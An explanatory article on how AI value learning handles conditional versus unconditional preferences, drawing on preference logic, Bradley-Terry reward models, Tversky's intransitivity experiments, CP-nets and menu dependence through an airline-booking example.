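# Conditional and unconditional preferences in AI value learning

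## What a conditional preference is, and why a learner can miss it

A conditional preference is a preference for one thing over another that holds only under some condition, while an unconditional preference holds in all circumstances. People seldom say which they mean. A traveller who tells a booking program "I like JetBlue" may mean that it should book JetBlue when the fares are close. If the program must book the next trip by itself and JetBlue costs $150 more than Delta that day, the remark alone doesn't determine which airline to book, because the traveller didn't mention fares.

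Logicians have studied the form of such statements since the 1950s, and economists and psychologists have their own accounts of preferences that change with the situation. The topic matters for AI because developers train systems on choices, comparisons and remarks that people make in particular circumstances, and the systems then have to act in other circumstances.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar traveller, who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight happens to be expensive. A program that saw only the chosen flight would guess that the traveller may like expensive JetBlue flights. The wording helps a little, because the traveller named the airline and not the price. But the traveller may still prefer cheap flights, all else equal, and the airline may have mattered more this time. The choice and the wording together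 are consistent with several different sets of preferences.

### From choices to scores

To prefer A to B is to rank A higher than B. A choice is the act of taking one of the available options on one occasion, and it is only evidence of the ranking behind it. A utility function, written u, gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, comparisons or words, so that an AI system can act on it. The result is often a reward model, which developers train on human or AI judgements to score outcomes or replies.

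Getting from judgements to scores takes an assumption about how the scores show up in the judgements. A standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

The left side is the chance that a judge prefers A to B. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 95% when A leads by three. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The same idea extends to more than two options. Lin and colleagues, for instance, assume that the chance that a speaker refers to an option is proportional to exp(βr), where r is the option's reward and β measures how reliably people choose the best one. With two options and β equal to 1, dividing A's term by the sum of both terms gives the formula above.

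Developers fit a reward model by using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from judgements. They collect pairs of outcomes or replies and record which one the judge preferred. The model, usually a neural network, scores each member of a pair, and the formula turns the two scores into a probability for the judge's actual choice. Training then adjusts the network to lower the sum of −log p(preferred over rejected) across all the pairs. A confident wrong prediction adds a lot to that sum, so training moves the gaps between scores towards values that match the frequencies in the data.

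A condition can disappear here. Suppose we have a record of 100 bookings by our traveller. In 90 of them, the fares were within $30 of each other and the traveller flew JetBlue. In the other ten, JetBlue cost at least $100 more and the traveller flew Delta. If we fit a model whose only input is the airline, the best fit puts JetBlue ahead by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2 points, because that gap gives a 90% chance of JetBlue. The model still predicts a 90% chance of JetBlue on a day when JetBlue costs $150 more, although the traveller flew Delta every time the difference was at least $100. The arithmetic is correct, but u doesn't take the fare as an input, so a sharp rule about fares shows up as a strong but slightly noisy preference for an airline. A model that included the fares might find the rule.

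### "All else equal"

Context here means anything other than the options themselves that can change which option someone prefers. If the options are two airlines, their fares are context. Let J(x) be a JetBlue flight at fare x and D(y) be an otherwise identical Delta flight at fare y. Someone with an unconditional preference for JetBlue prefers J(x) to D(y) for every x and y. Someone with a conditional preference for JetBlue prefers J(x) to D(y) only when the fares meet some requirement, such as JetBlue costing at most $30 more than Delta.

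Philosophers have mostly worked on a third statement, that J(x) ranks above D(x) for every x. In other words, JetBlue is preferred whenever both airlines charge the same fare, whatever that fare is. This is a preference *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made it central to the logic of preference in a 1963 book. Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, calls a preference between two states of affairs "holistic" when it holds ceteris paribus. He explains this as a corresponding preference between any two possible worlds (complete ways things might be) that "differ only in those two states and in no others". He adds that holistic preferences do not put all states in a single order, and blames much of the earlier confusion on a failure to notice this.

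The 1963 book put the idea as a rule for rewriting sentences, one of five principles that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) sets out. The rule goes by the name of amplification. Someone prefers p to q if and only if, for any further fact r, that person prefers p-with-r to q-with-r and also prefers p-without-r to q-without-r:

p > q ↔ ((p ∧ r) > (q ∧ r)) ∧ ((p ∧ ¬r) > (q ∧ ¬r))

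The fact r must be one that neither p nor q mentions, because nobody can compare JetBlue with Delta while keeping "the flight is a JetBlue flight" fixed. The rule never compares p-with-r to q-without-r. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) illustrates this with a person who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, whether or not they have boots, but would take an umbrella and boots over a raincoat and no boots. This last choice does not contradict the preference for raincoats, because only one of the options includes boots. The traveller's problem is the same, with $150 in place of the boots.

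Van Benthem and colleagues note that von Wright called a preference "unconditional" if it satisfies amplification, meaning that it survives any change in the surroundings that affects both options. A preference for JetBlue whatever each airline charges is much stronger. From here on, "unconditional" has only this stronger sense.

### Alike in which respects?

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to give planning programs something better than a list of goals. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman complained that AI relied on goal conditions that seemed to express desirability absolutely, which gave no way to rank one goal against another. Nobody can rank every possible outcome, so a program needs general statements of preference, which raises the question of what such a statement commits its speaker to.

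*Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) shows why "p is better than q" should not be read as "every outcome with p is at least as good as every outcome with q." Suppose high-paying jobs are better than low-paying ones, and jobs with short hours are better than jobs with long hours. Under this reading, a high-paying job with long hours is at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours because of the pay, but also no better because of the hours. The two must then be equally good, so a person cannot prefer either one. Doyle and Wellman prove that however many such statements a person makes, outcomes fall into only three grades, with all the mixed outcomes in the middle one.

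The same result applies to the airline example. A program that interprets "JetBlue is better than Delta" and "cheap is better than expensive" in this way must rate an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight equally, even though the traveller prefers one to the other.

Their repair restricts which outcomes the statement compares. On their definition, p is over q when the first outcome is at least as good as the second in every pair that meets these requirements:

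- the first outcome has p and lacks q;
- the second has q and lacks p;
- the two are equivalent in the respects that the context picks out.

Doyle and Wellman call the last of these a contextual equivalence. It sorts outcomes into groups, and the statement compares outcomes only within a group. Von Wright wanted the two worlds to match in everything else, while Doyle and Wellman let whoever sets up the problem choose what has to match. This is more practical, but that person has to make the choice even though the speaker has usually not listed what should match. Sven Ove Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* leaves the same choice open through a function that selects which pairs of alternatives are relevant to the comparison.

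A badly chosen grouping can undo the repair. If the grouping ignores fares, a $350 JetBlue flight and a $200 Delta flight land in the same group, and a preference for JetBlue "all else equal" requires the program to rank the first above the second. If the grouping puts all flights in one group, the definition becomes the every-over-every reading that Doyle and Wellman rejected. The model with only the airline as its input has this problem, because its input contains no other differences between flights.

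Doyle and Wellman also define a preference within a restricted range of cases, "p over q in r", such as JetBlue over Delta on domestic routes. This is effectively a conditional preference. They prove that if the general preference for p over q fails, q is strictly better than p in some range of cases, perhaps a very small one. A false general rule therefore gives the opposite of what the person wants in those cases.

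### What the traveller's remark leaves open

The readings of "I like JetBlue" imply different choices when the fares differ. In each row below, the two flights differ only in airline and fare.

| Flights on offer | "JetBlue, all else equal" | "JetBlue, but only if it costs at most $30 more" | "JetBlue, whatever the price" |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue $200, Delta $200 | JetBlue | JetBlue | JetBlue |
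| JetBlue $220, Delta $200 | no verdict | JetBlue | JetBlue |
| JetBlue $350, Delta $200 | no verdict | no preference for JetBlue | JetBlue |

The first row cannot tell the readings apart, and a learner whose data consist of such rows has no grounds for choosing among them.

The traveller presumably also prefers lower fares, all else equal, which fills some of the blanks in the "all else equal" column. J(200) then ranks above D(200), which ranks above D(350), so a JetBlue flight at $200 beats a Delta flight at $350. The same two ceteris paribus preferences settle every case in which JetBlue is cheaper. (Doyle and Wellman point out that such reasoning can stall when the intermediate outcome does not exist, and suggest using a fictitious one.) When JetBlue is more expensive, the two preferences conflict and cannot be chained to rank the flights. The traveller's unspoken condition concerns only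 these cases, and more "all else equal" statements about airlines and fares will not capture it.

Doyle and Wellman argue from ordinary usage that people state general preferences ceteris paribus, or "all else equal". People say that Danes are taller than Sicilians, and a clothing manufacturer can act on this even though plenty of Sicilians are taller than plenty of Danes. This is good evidence that general comparisons are rarely meant to cover every pair, but weaker evidence that they mean "all else equal", because they could also mean "all else normal". Van Benthem and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers red wine to white unless the meal is fish. This is a general preference for red wine under the "all else normal" reading, which treats fish as an abnormal case, but not under the "all else equal" reading, because the person prefers white when both wines are served with fish.

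The normality reading may be more useful for a booking assistant. Two flights almost never differ only in airline, so a strict "all else equal" would give the assistant almost nothing to go on. If small differences in fare are normal, "I like JetBlue" covers them, and a gap of $150 is an exception, like the fish. But what the speaker considers normal is then also part of the context, and the logic does not supply it. Neither reading makes the remark mean "JetBlue, whatever the price". A learner that reaches that conclusion has an overgeneralised rule, which is a preference that has lost its condition and that the system applies even where the condition fails.

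### Basic and non-basic judgements

The economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction among value judgements in general. In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), he calls a judgement basic to a person if that person would hold to it under all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic if some change in the facts would lead the person to give it up. In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin credits Sen, among others, with fighting what Mongin calls a crude view, which many economists took for granted, that people can argue rationally about mathematics and facts but never about values. Sen's distinction counts against this view because people can argue rationally about a non-basic judgement, which facts can overturn.

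Sen's distinction differs from von Wright's because it depends on whether the judgement would hold if the facts were different, rather than on whether the two options differ in anything else. The traveller may prefer JetBlue, all else equal, only because they believe its seats have more legroom. That preference passes von Wright's test as things stand, but it is still non-basic, since learning that Delta had refitted its fleet could end it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a clearer example, from the logicians Jérôme Lang and Leendert van der Torre, in which a diner wants the sushi on a plate but no longer wants it after learning that the fish is old.

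A single reversal shows that a judgement is non-basic, but no number of consistent choices can show that it is basic, because the circumstance that would reverse it may not have come up yet. A hundred JetBlue bookings at matching fares are compatible with a traveller who would pay anything to fly JetBlue and with one who would switch over a $31 difference. A learner that stores the remark as an unconditional rule therefore assumes that the traveller's judgement is basic with respect to fares, on evidence that could never establish this.

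This leaves two questions. The first is what structure lies behind a statement like "I like JetBlue". The speaker might value flying JetBlue at a fixed dollar amount. They might follow a lexicographic semiorder, a rule that decides by fare unless the fares are close, and then by airline. Or they might have rankings that vary with the situation, which computer scientists represent with a conditional preference network, or CP-net. The second question is whether systems that learn from choices, comparisons and words recover that structure or learn an overgeneralised rule instead.

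## Three structures behind a preference that depends on price

Suppose the traveller flies JetBlue whenever its fare is close to Delta's, and flies Delta otherwise. A traveller who places the same extra value on flying JetBlue on every trip would make these choices. So the utility function behind them need not be a conditional one in which the airline matters only when fares are close.

### A fixed value for a favourite airline

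Say that flying JetBlue is worth $30 to the traveller, whatever the fare. The utility of a flight, in dollars, is then

u(flight) = 30 × (1 if JetBlue, 0 if Delta) − fare

A traveller scores each flight as minus its fare in dollars, plus a $30 bonus if the airline is JetBlue. A $220 JetBlue flight scores −190 and a $200 Delta flight scores −200, so the traveller takes JetBlue. If the JetBlue fare rises to $260, that flight scores −230 and the traveller takes Delta. The choice depends on the fares, but the bonus stays at $30. This is a compensatory trade-off, in which enough of one feature makes up for less of another, and the weights on the features stay fixed.

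If the earlier model of the traveller's bookings includes fares as inputs, it can reproduce all 100 bookings with fixed weights and any value for JetBlue between $30 and $100. The Bradley-Terry model can also represent this preference without a conditional term. If one point of score corresponds to $10, JetBlue scores one point higher than its competitor when it costs $20 more and three points lower when it costs $60 more, so the predicted chance of a JetBlue booking falls from 73% to 5%.

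Only a change in the $30 would show that the weight itself is conditional. If the traveller pays up to $30 extra for JetBlue on short flights and up to $80 extra on long ones, how much they value the airline depends on flight length. Choices that switch as the fare gap grows, with everything else fixed, can't show that the weight is conditional.

### Deciding by price unless prices are close

The traveller might also follow the remark literally, by looking at the fares first and at the airline only if the fares are close. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied this kind of rule, called a lexicographic semiorder. A person following it chooses by the most important attribute if the options differ on it by more than some threshold, and otherwise by the next attribute. Tversky's example is an employer who wants the more intelligent of two applicants but knows that test scores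 are unreliable. If the scores differ by no more than three IQ points, the employer hires the more experienced applicant. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, note that price may matter most in choosing a house, but few people would give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

The rule can produce a cycle when, for example, three flights cost $200, $225 and $250, the more expensive flights are on better carriers, and the traveller treats fares within $30 of each other as close.

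| Flights compared | Fare gap | What decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 and $225 | $25 | carrier | $225 |
| $225 and $250 | $25 | carrier | $250 |
| $200 and $250 | $50 | fare | $200 |

Each choice looks sensible, but no utility function can reproduce all three. It would have to score the $250 flight above the $225 one, the $225 flight above the $200 one, and the $200 flight above the $250 one. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Numbers are ordered transitively, so any rule that gives each option one number and picks the highest produces transitive preferences.

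A cycle also doesn't determine which flight to book when all three are available. Manzini and Mariotti resolve this by elimination. The buyer first discards every option that is worse than another by more than the threshold on the first attribute, then applies the same rule to the remaining options on the next attribute. Here the traveller discards the $250 flight because it costs $50 more than the cheapest, then chooses the $225 flight for its better carrier. Yet the traveller prefers the $250 flight to the $225 flight when only those two are available.

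Manzini and Mariotti also prove that if the number of attributes is unlimited, every set of pairwise choices fits some lexicographic semiorder. The proof gives each option its own "attribute", on which that option scores 1, everything it beats scores −1 and everything else scores 0. Only a gap of more than 1 counts, so each attribute settles only the comparisons that its own option wins. The claim that someone follows a semiorder is therefore testable only if we fix in advance which attributes the person may use.

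### When the trade-off and the threshold agree

With one favoured airline and one price, the two rules are almost impossible to tell apart, even from a thousand bookings. Take a JetBlue flight at fare x and a Delta flight at fare y. Under the trade-off, the traveller picks JetBlue if x − y is less than $30. Under the threshold rule, the traveller picks the cheaper flight if the fares differ by more than $30 and JetBlue otherwise, which means picking JetBlue whenever x − y is at most $30. The rules differ only when JetBlue costs exactly $30 more, where the trade-off gives a tie and the threshold rule picks JetBlue. (The threshold rule also leaves a tie between two JetBlue flights at $200 and $220, but the traveller would presumably take the cheaper one.)

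Adding a third grade of carrier distinguishes fixed dollar values from the threshold rule. Suppose the traveller makes the first two choices in the table above. If each carrier has a fixed dollar value, the middle carrier must be worth over $25 more than the worst, and the best over $25 more than the middle. The best carrier is then worth over $50 more than the worst, so the traveller must prefer it at $250 to the worst carrier at $200. Under the threshold rule, the traveller prefers the worst carrier at $200.

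A third attribute can also distinguish the trade-off from the threshold rule. Suppose JetBlue and a nonstop route are each worth an extra $30 to a traveler, and the alternative is a one-stop Delta flight that is $40 cheaper. Under the trade-off, the traveler would pay the extra $40 for a nonstop JetBlue flight, but not for a flight with only one of those advantages. Under the threshold rule, the traveler takes the cheaper flight regardless of airline or route, because a $40 gap is enough to decide the choice.

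### Tversky's experiments

Tversky used five gambles to look for the cycle. Gamble a offered a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, down to gamble e with an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed each prize in dollars but each chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the higher probability when comparing a with e.

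Tversky tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices leaned that way. They came back for five weekly sessions and chose between each pair 20 times in all. People don't always repeat their choices, so he counted one gamble as preferred to another if a person chose it more than half the time. By that definition, six of the eight had cycles, and his statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another participant explained that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were similar and the higher probability when they were very different. Asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

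The spacing of the gambles affected how many students met the screening criterion for a cycle. Among 36 other students, 13 met it with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he shrank the steps in prize.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between hypothetical college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. The instructions said that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Tversky kept 15 of the students, estimated each student's threshold from a preliminary session, and used it to create new applicants. In the test, 30.7% of the triples of applicants were intransitive. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%, and the semiorder predicted 30.2%. None of the students had noticed any inconsistency, and a few firmly denied that any was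 possible.

Tversky presented this as evidence that reliable cycles can occur under the right conditions, and made no claim about how common they are. He had selected both the participants and the options to produce cycles.

Such data are a problem for any learner that gives each option a score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) states exactly when a Bradley-Terry score can fit a set of comparisons. There must be a positive number h(x, y) for each option y in each context x, such that

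odds of choosing y over y′ in context x = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

Odds therefore multiply along a chain. For participant 1, the odds between neighbouring gambles are 3, 5.67, 4 and 5.67, and their product is about 385. Scores that matched these four figures would predict that the participant chooses a over e 99.7% of the time, but the participant actually did so 15% of the time. Because h can depend on the context, the formula allows rankings to differ between contexts, though not a cycle within one context.

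### Do the cycles show intransitive preferences?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that Tversky's data don't show this. They describe a student who regularly offers an adviser two of three meeting places. The adviser picks the one nearer to that day's classroom, and teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. The adviser has a consistent ranking every day, but the choices look like a cycle when the student pools the days: the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

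The day of the week is hidden context here, meaning it affects the judgement but is missing from the learner's inputs. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices would give all three places the same score, and so predict a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. If the day were also an input, the model could learn each day's ranking.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a weaker hypothesis, that each choice comes from some transitive ranking but that the ranking may vary from one occasion to the next. This still rules out some patterns. For any three options, the choice probabilities must satisfy

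P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Someone who chooses x over y and y over z 90% of the time each, for example, has to choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Tversky's participant 1 chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, which requires choosing a over e at least 30% of the time, but the participant did so only 15% of the time. With only 20 choices per pair, a shortfall of this size could easily be chance. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one such inequality, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them.

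The same researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened. Each person made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of gambles: Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as movie rentals and paperbacks. Of the 54 tests, two showed significant violations, both from the same person. This is good evidence that stable cycles are uncommon among unscreened people, but weaker evidence against cycles in the people Tversky selected.

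Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, took a different approach and tested other predictions of the threshold rule. One is that if an attribute has priority and the options differ on it by enough, no change in the other attributes can reverse the choice. In one pair, 238 students chose between gambles with 100 tickets each:

- 10 tickets for $100 and 90 for nothing;
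- 10 tickets for $98 and 90 for $20.

Asked twice, 195 of them took the $98 gamble both times, presumably because of the $20 consolation prize. Birnbaum then kept the $20 gap between the lowest prizes but offered 99 tickets for $100 against 10 tickets for $22. Now 175 took the $100 gamble both times. He used similar pairs to test whether the top prize or the probability might have priority instead. Across all 16 choices, 96 students gave exactly the answers Birnbaum had predicted from a model that takes a weighted average of the prizes. Only 15 matched any of the 480 versions of the threshold rule he considered.

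In another test, with 242 students, Birnbaum checked whether two changes could together reverse a choice that neither could reverse alone. Before either change, only 11% preferred the safer gamble. This rose to 33% when he cut the risky gamble's chance of $100 from 90% to 10%, and to 22% when he instead cut its lower prize from $50 to nothing and the safer gamble's from $50 to $10. When he made both changes, it rose to 79%. No threshold rule of the kind he tested produces this pattern. Switching between threshold rules from one question to the next can't explain it either, because that could raise the last figure to at most 33 + 22 = 55%.

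Birnbaum also looked for cycles directly, including one that a prominent threshold rule predicts. In a test with 266 students, 18 showed that cycle in one version, nine showed it in the other, and nobody showed it in both. He reports that in an earlier study with Tversky's own gambles, the condition most favourable to cycles, which showed probabilities as pie charts without numbers, produced repeated cycles in 14 of 361 people.

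These results count heavily against the threshold rule as a general account of how people choose between gambles. They do not rule out every kind of cycle, because, as Tversky pointed out, a cycle doesn't require a threshold. People may compare options one attribute at a time, turn each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. In Tversky's additive difference model, x is at least as good as y if

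φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … ≥ 0

where each u gives the value of one attribute and each φ turns a difference in value into an advantage. If every φ is a straight line, this is the ordinary trade-off with fixed weights. If one φ is flat up to a threshold and then jumps, it approaches the semiorder. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes the model is transitive only if every φ is a straight line.

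For example, suppose each step up in carrier counts for 20 points and a fare gap of d dollars counts for d²/50 points, so doubling the gap quadruples its points. A $25 gap counts for 12.5 points, so the traveller will pay it for one step up in carrier. A $50 gap counts for 50 points, so the traveller won't pay it for two steps up, which are worth only 40. The traveller's preferences form the same cycle as before, although every dollar counts in every comparison.

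Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared a simple version of this weighing model with a threshold model, using Tversky's data and four replications. For 41 of the 90 people with usable data, the Bayesian analysis strongly supported one or both models in a form that produces cycles. The weighing model did better for 31 of the 41, the threshold model did better for four, and neither was clearly better for the other six. For 27 of the 90, the favoured model was also incompatible with the varying transitive rankings of Regenwetter and colleagues, but only one of those 27 came from that group's own replication.

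The cycles were also fairly predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used people's choices in one set of trials to predict who would show cycles in another. The analysis supported a cyclic model for 20 of the 29 people they had picked out and only five of the other 31, a difference that is hard to explain as noise. However, the figure of 41 in 90 is not an estimate for people in general, because two of the five studies had screened their participants for cycles.

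A fixed trade-off is therefore a better first guess than a strict threshold for a program that learns how someone books flights. The evidence is indirect, since most of it comes from students choosing between small gambles. The cycles have also been easiest to produce when people had to judge probabilities by eye, whereas fares are exact numbers. But the way a website displays flights may matter. Tversky expected people to compare options attribute by attribute when the display shows one attribute at a time, and to form an overall value for each option when they see the options one by one.

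### When the ranking itself reverses

Another of Birnbaum's tests suggests a different structure. He gave 153 students a choice between a gamble with prizes of $95 and $5 and a safer one with prizes of $55 and $20. Both gambles had the same chance of paying the higher prize, and he varied that chance from question to question. When it was 1%, 83% of the students chose the safer gamble, and when it was 99%, 17% did. A threshold rule can't produce this reversal, because it ignores anything the two options share. The additive difference model can't either, because a shared attribute contributes a difference of zero.

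This is an example of preferential dependence, in which the ranking of one feature's values (or of combinations of several features) changes with the value of another feature. A more everyday case is a passenger who prefers a window seat on overnight flights, to lean against the wall and sleep, and an aisle seat during the day. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, define the opposite case, preferential independence. A feature X is preferentially independent of the remaining features Y if, for all values x₁ and x₂ of X and all values y₁ and y₂ of Y,

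x₁y₁ is at least as good as x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ is at least as good as x₂y₂

The seat fails this test. With "overnight" in both options the window wins, and with "daytime" in both options the aisle wins.

No fixed weights can reproduce the reversal. If the utility of a flight is one number for the seat plus another for the time of day, the time cancels out whenever both options share it. The gap between window and aisle is then the same day and night, but the reversal requires it to be positive overnight and negative in the daytime. Scoring each combination of seat and time solves this, for example with 1 for window-overnight and aisle-daytime and 0 for the other two. This is an ordinary utility function, and its ranking has no cycles. A conditional preference of this kind rules out only utility functions that add up a separate score for each feature.

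Unlike the preference for the seat, the traveller's preference for JetBlue passes the test. Whenever both airlines charge the same fare, whatever it is, the traveller prefers JetBlue, so the ranking of the airlines never reverses. This is true under both the $30 trade-off and the threshold rule.

In an intermediate case, a passenger always prefers the aisle seat, but would pay up to $10 extra for it on a short flight and up to $40 extra on a long one. Flight length never changes the ranking of the seats alone, but it can change the ranking of seat and fare together. If an aisle seat costs $20 more than a window seat, it is worth taking only on the long flight. A learner that checks one feature at a time for reversals would miss this dependence.

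### CP-nets

Boutilier and colleagues introduced CP-nets as a compact way to record what people say they prefer, including rankings that reverse in this way. A CP-net is a graph with one node for each feature. Arrows run from a feature's "parents" to that feature, and its parents are the features that can change how its values are ranked. Each node has a table that ranks its feature's values for every combination of the parents' values, with all other features held equal.

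Take a passenger who prefers flying by day and whose favourite seat depends on the time. The net has an arrow from time to seat, and these tables:

| Feature | Condition | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Time | none | daytime over overnight |
| Seat | daytime | aisle over window |
| Seat | overnight | window over aisle |

To show that one flight is better than another, we look for a chain of changes that leads from the worse flight to the better one. Each step changes one feature, and the table for that feature must rank the new value higher. Starting from an aisle seat overnight, the passenger improves the flight by switching to a window seat. Moving that window seat to a daytime flight is a further improvement, and so is then switching to the aisle. The full ranking, from best to worst, is:

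1. daytime, aisle
2. daytime, window
3. overnight, window
4. overnight, aisle

So the passenger prefers the wrong seat on a daytime flight to the right seat on an overnight one. Both are window seats, so the table for time alone determines this preference, even though the passenger never said that time matters more than the seat. Boutilier and colleagues found the same thing, "somewhat surprisingly", in a net about soup and wine. Violating the preference for a parent is worse than violating the preference for its child.

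The best option in a net without loops is easy to find. We start with the features that have no parents, give each its best value, and work down the arrows. If only overnight flights are available, we fix the time first, then use the table to choose the window seat. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to lay out medical records. When a doctor opens one part of a scan, the system recalculates how to show the other images and notes.

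Comparing two arbitrary options is harder, because there may be no chain between them. Suppose a net contains only "JetBlue over Delta" and "low fare over high fare", with no arrow between them. It ranks a cheap JetBlue flight first and an expensive Delta flight last, but it doesn't rank an expensive JetBlue flight against a cheap Delta flight, because switching between them improves one feature and worsens the other. Adding an arrow from fare to airline wouldn't help, since the traveller prefers JetBlue at any shared fare and every row of the table would be the same. CP-nets can't express how much one feature is worth in terms of another, so they can't represent the traveller's $30. The fare gap between two flights can't be a node either, because each node is a feature of a single flight.

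Indifference causes another difficulty. Suppose the passenger doesn't care when the flight leaves but still wants an aisle seat by day and a window seat overnight. If we enter "no preference" in the table for time, the net becomes inconsistent. Daytime-aisle beats daytime-window, which is as good as overnight-window, which beats overnight-aisle, which is as good as daytime-aisle, so daytime-aisle ranks above itself. "No preference" means that, all else equal, the time makes no difference for either seat, and that is false for this passenger. Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging the two features into one, or letting each be a parent of the other. Nets with such loops can be consistent but aren't guaranteed to be. When the schedule fixes the time, a booking program can avoid the problem by ranking only the seats.

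Other graphs add the missing numbers. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) lists several relatives of CP-nets, including UCP-nets, which attach utilities to the tables, and GAI networks, which add up scores for small groups of features. A group containing airline and fare could hold the $30, and one containing seat and time could hold the reversal. The paper notes that such graphs record whatever dependencies a person has. Its own proposal uses causal beliefs to work out which features a person should value independently, so that a change in those beliefs changes only part of the utility function. For instance, the passenger who wants the window only in order to sleep might stop wanting it after learning that the aisle seats recline further.

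### Learning a CP-net from data

Ten features with two values each make 1,024 possible flights, too many for anyone to rank. But if each feature has at most one parent, the tables of a CP-net have at most 19 rows in total. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) works out how much data a learner needs to find such a net by asking questions or using random examples.

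A learner that can choose its questions does well by asking about pairs of options that differ in a single feature, such as two flights that are identical except for the seat. It then repeats the question with every other feature switched. If the answer reverses, some other feature is a parent of the seat, and the learner finds out which by repeatedly halving the list of candidates. For n features and e arrows, this takes about 2n + e log n questions, or about 50 for ten features and nine arrows. The number of questions rises steeply if features can have more parents, because each additional parent doubles the rows in that feature's table. With up to three parents per feature, ten features can need 63 rows.

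With random examples, the number needed for one-parent nets grows at least in proportion to

(1/ε) × (n + ln(1/δ))

where ε is the share of errors that we are willing to accept and δ is the chance we accept of exceeding it. This is also roughly linear in the number of features, which is encouraging. But the guarantee covers only the average error on examples like those in the data. Suppose 2% of a passenger's seat choices are on overnight flights and we accept 5% errors. A net that always recommends the aisle then meets the standard, even though it is wrong on every overnight flight. A learner that can ask questions avoids this by asking about overnight flights directly. A record of past bookings offers no such chance, and it seldom contains two flights that differ in only one feature.

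### Telling the structures apart

| Structure | Formula | What a learner must represent | Observation that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory trade-off | u = value of carrier − fare, with fixed values | Fares as an input, and one weight for each feature | Two improvements that are each too small to justify a higher fare justify it together, and a feature that both options share makes no difference |
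| Lexicographic semiorder | Cheaper flight if fares differ by more than $30, otherwise better carrier | The order of the attributes and the threshold, applied to both options at once, because separate scores can't produce a cycle | The $225 flight beats the $200 one and the $250 flight beats the $225 one, but $200 beats $250, and no improvement in carrier makes up for a fare gap above $30 |
| Preferential dependence | u(window, overnight) > u(aisle, overnight), but u(aisle, daytime) > u(window, daytime) | Scores for combinations of features, or a table with a row for each condition | Changing a feature that both options share reverses the choice |

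## Preferences that change with the other options on offer

A traveller choosing between two flights may change their mind because of a third that they would never book. Suppose their employer queries anyone who books the most expensive flight on the list. If Delta costs $200 and JetBlue costs $220, the traveller books Delta. If United then adds a seat at $400, JetBlue is no longer the most expensive, and the traveller books JetBlue. This is called menu dependence, because the ranking of two options changes with the menu, the set of options available on that occasion.

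### What a fixed score rules out

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the assumption that a preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. For a single choice, it means that someone who takes x and rejects y won't switch to y when options are added to the menu, though they may switch to one of the new options. For repeated choices, it means that the odds of choosing x over y are the same on every menu that contains both.

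The Bradley-Terry model makes this assumption because it gives each option one fixed score. For a menu of any length, its formula is

p(x from the menu) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(z)), summed over every option z on the menu

Dividing p(x) by p(y) gives the odds of x over y. The sum cancels and leaves exp(u(x) − u(y)), which doesn't depend on the rest of the menu. A new option also makes the sum larger, so it can't raise the share of any existing option. Psychologists call this weaker property regularity.

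*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu et al., 2024) gives the example of two trips that both come with free coffee. Say 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. If we add a London trip without the coffee, the formula allows at most 30% of people to choose the original London trip. If 40% now choose it, no set of fixed scores fits people's choices from both menus.

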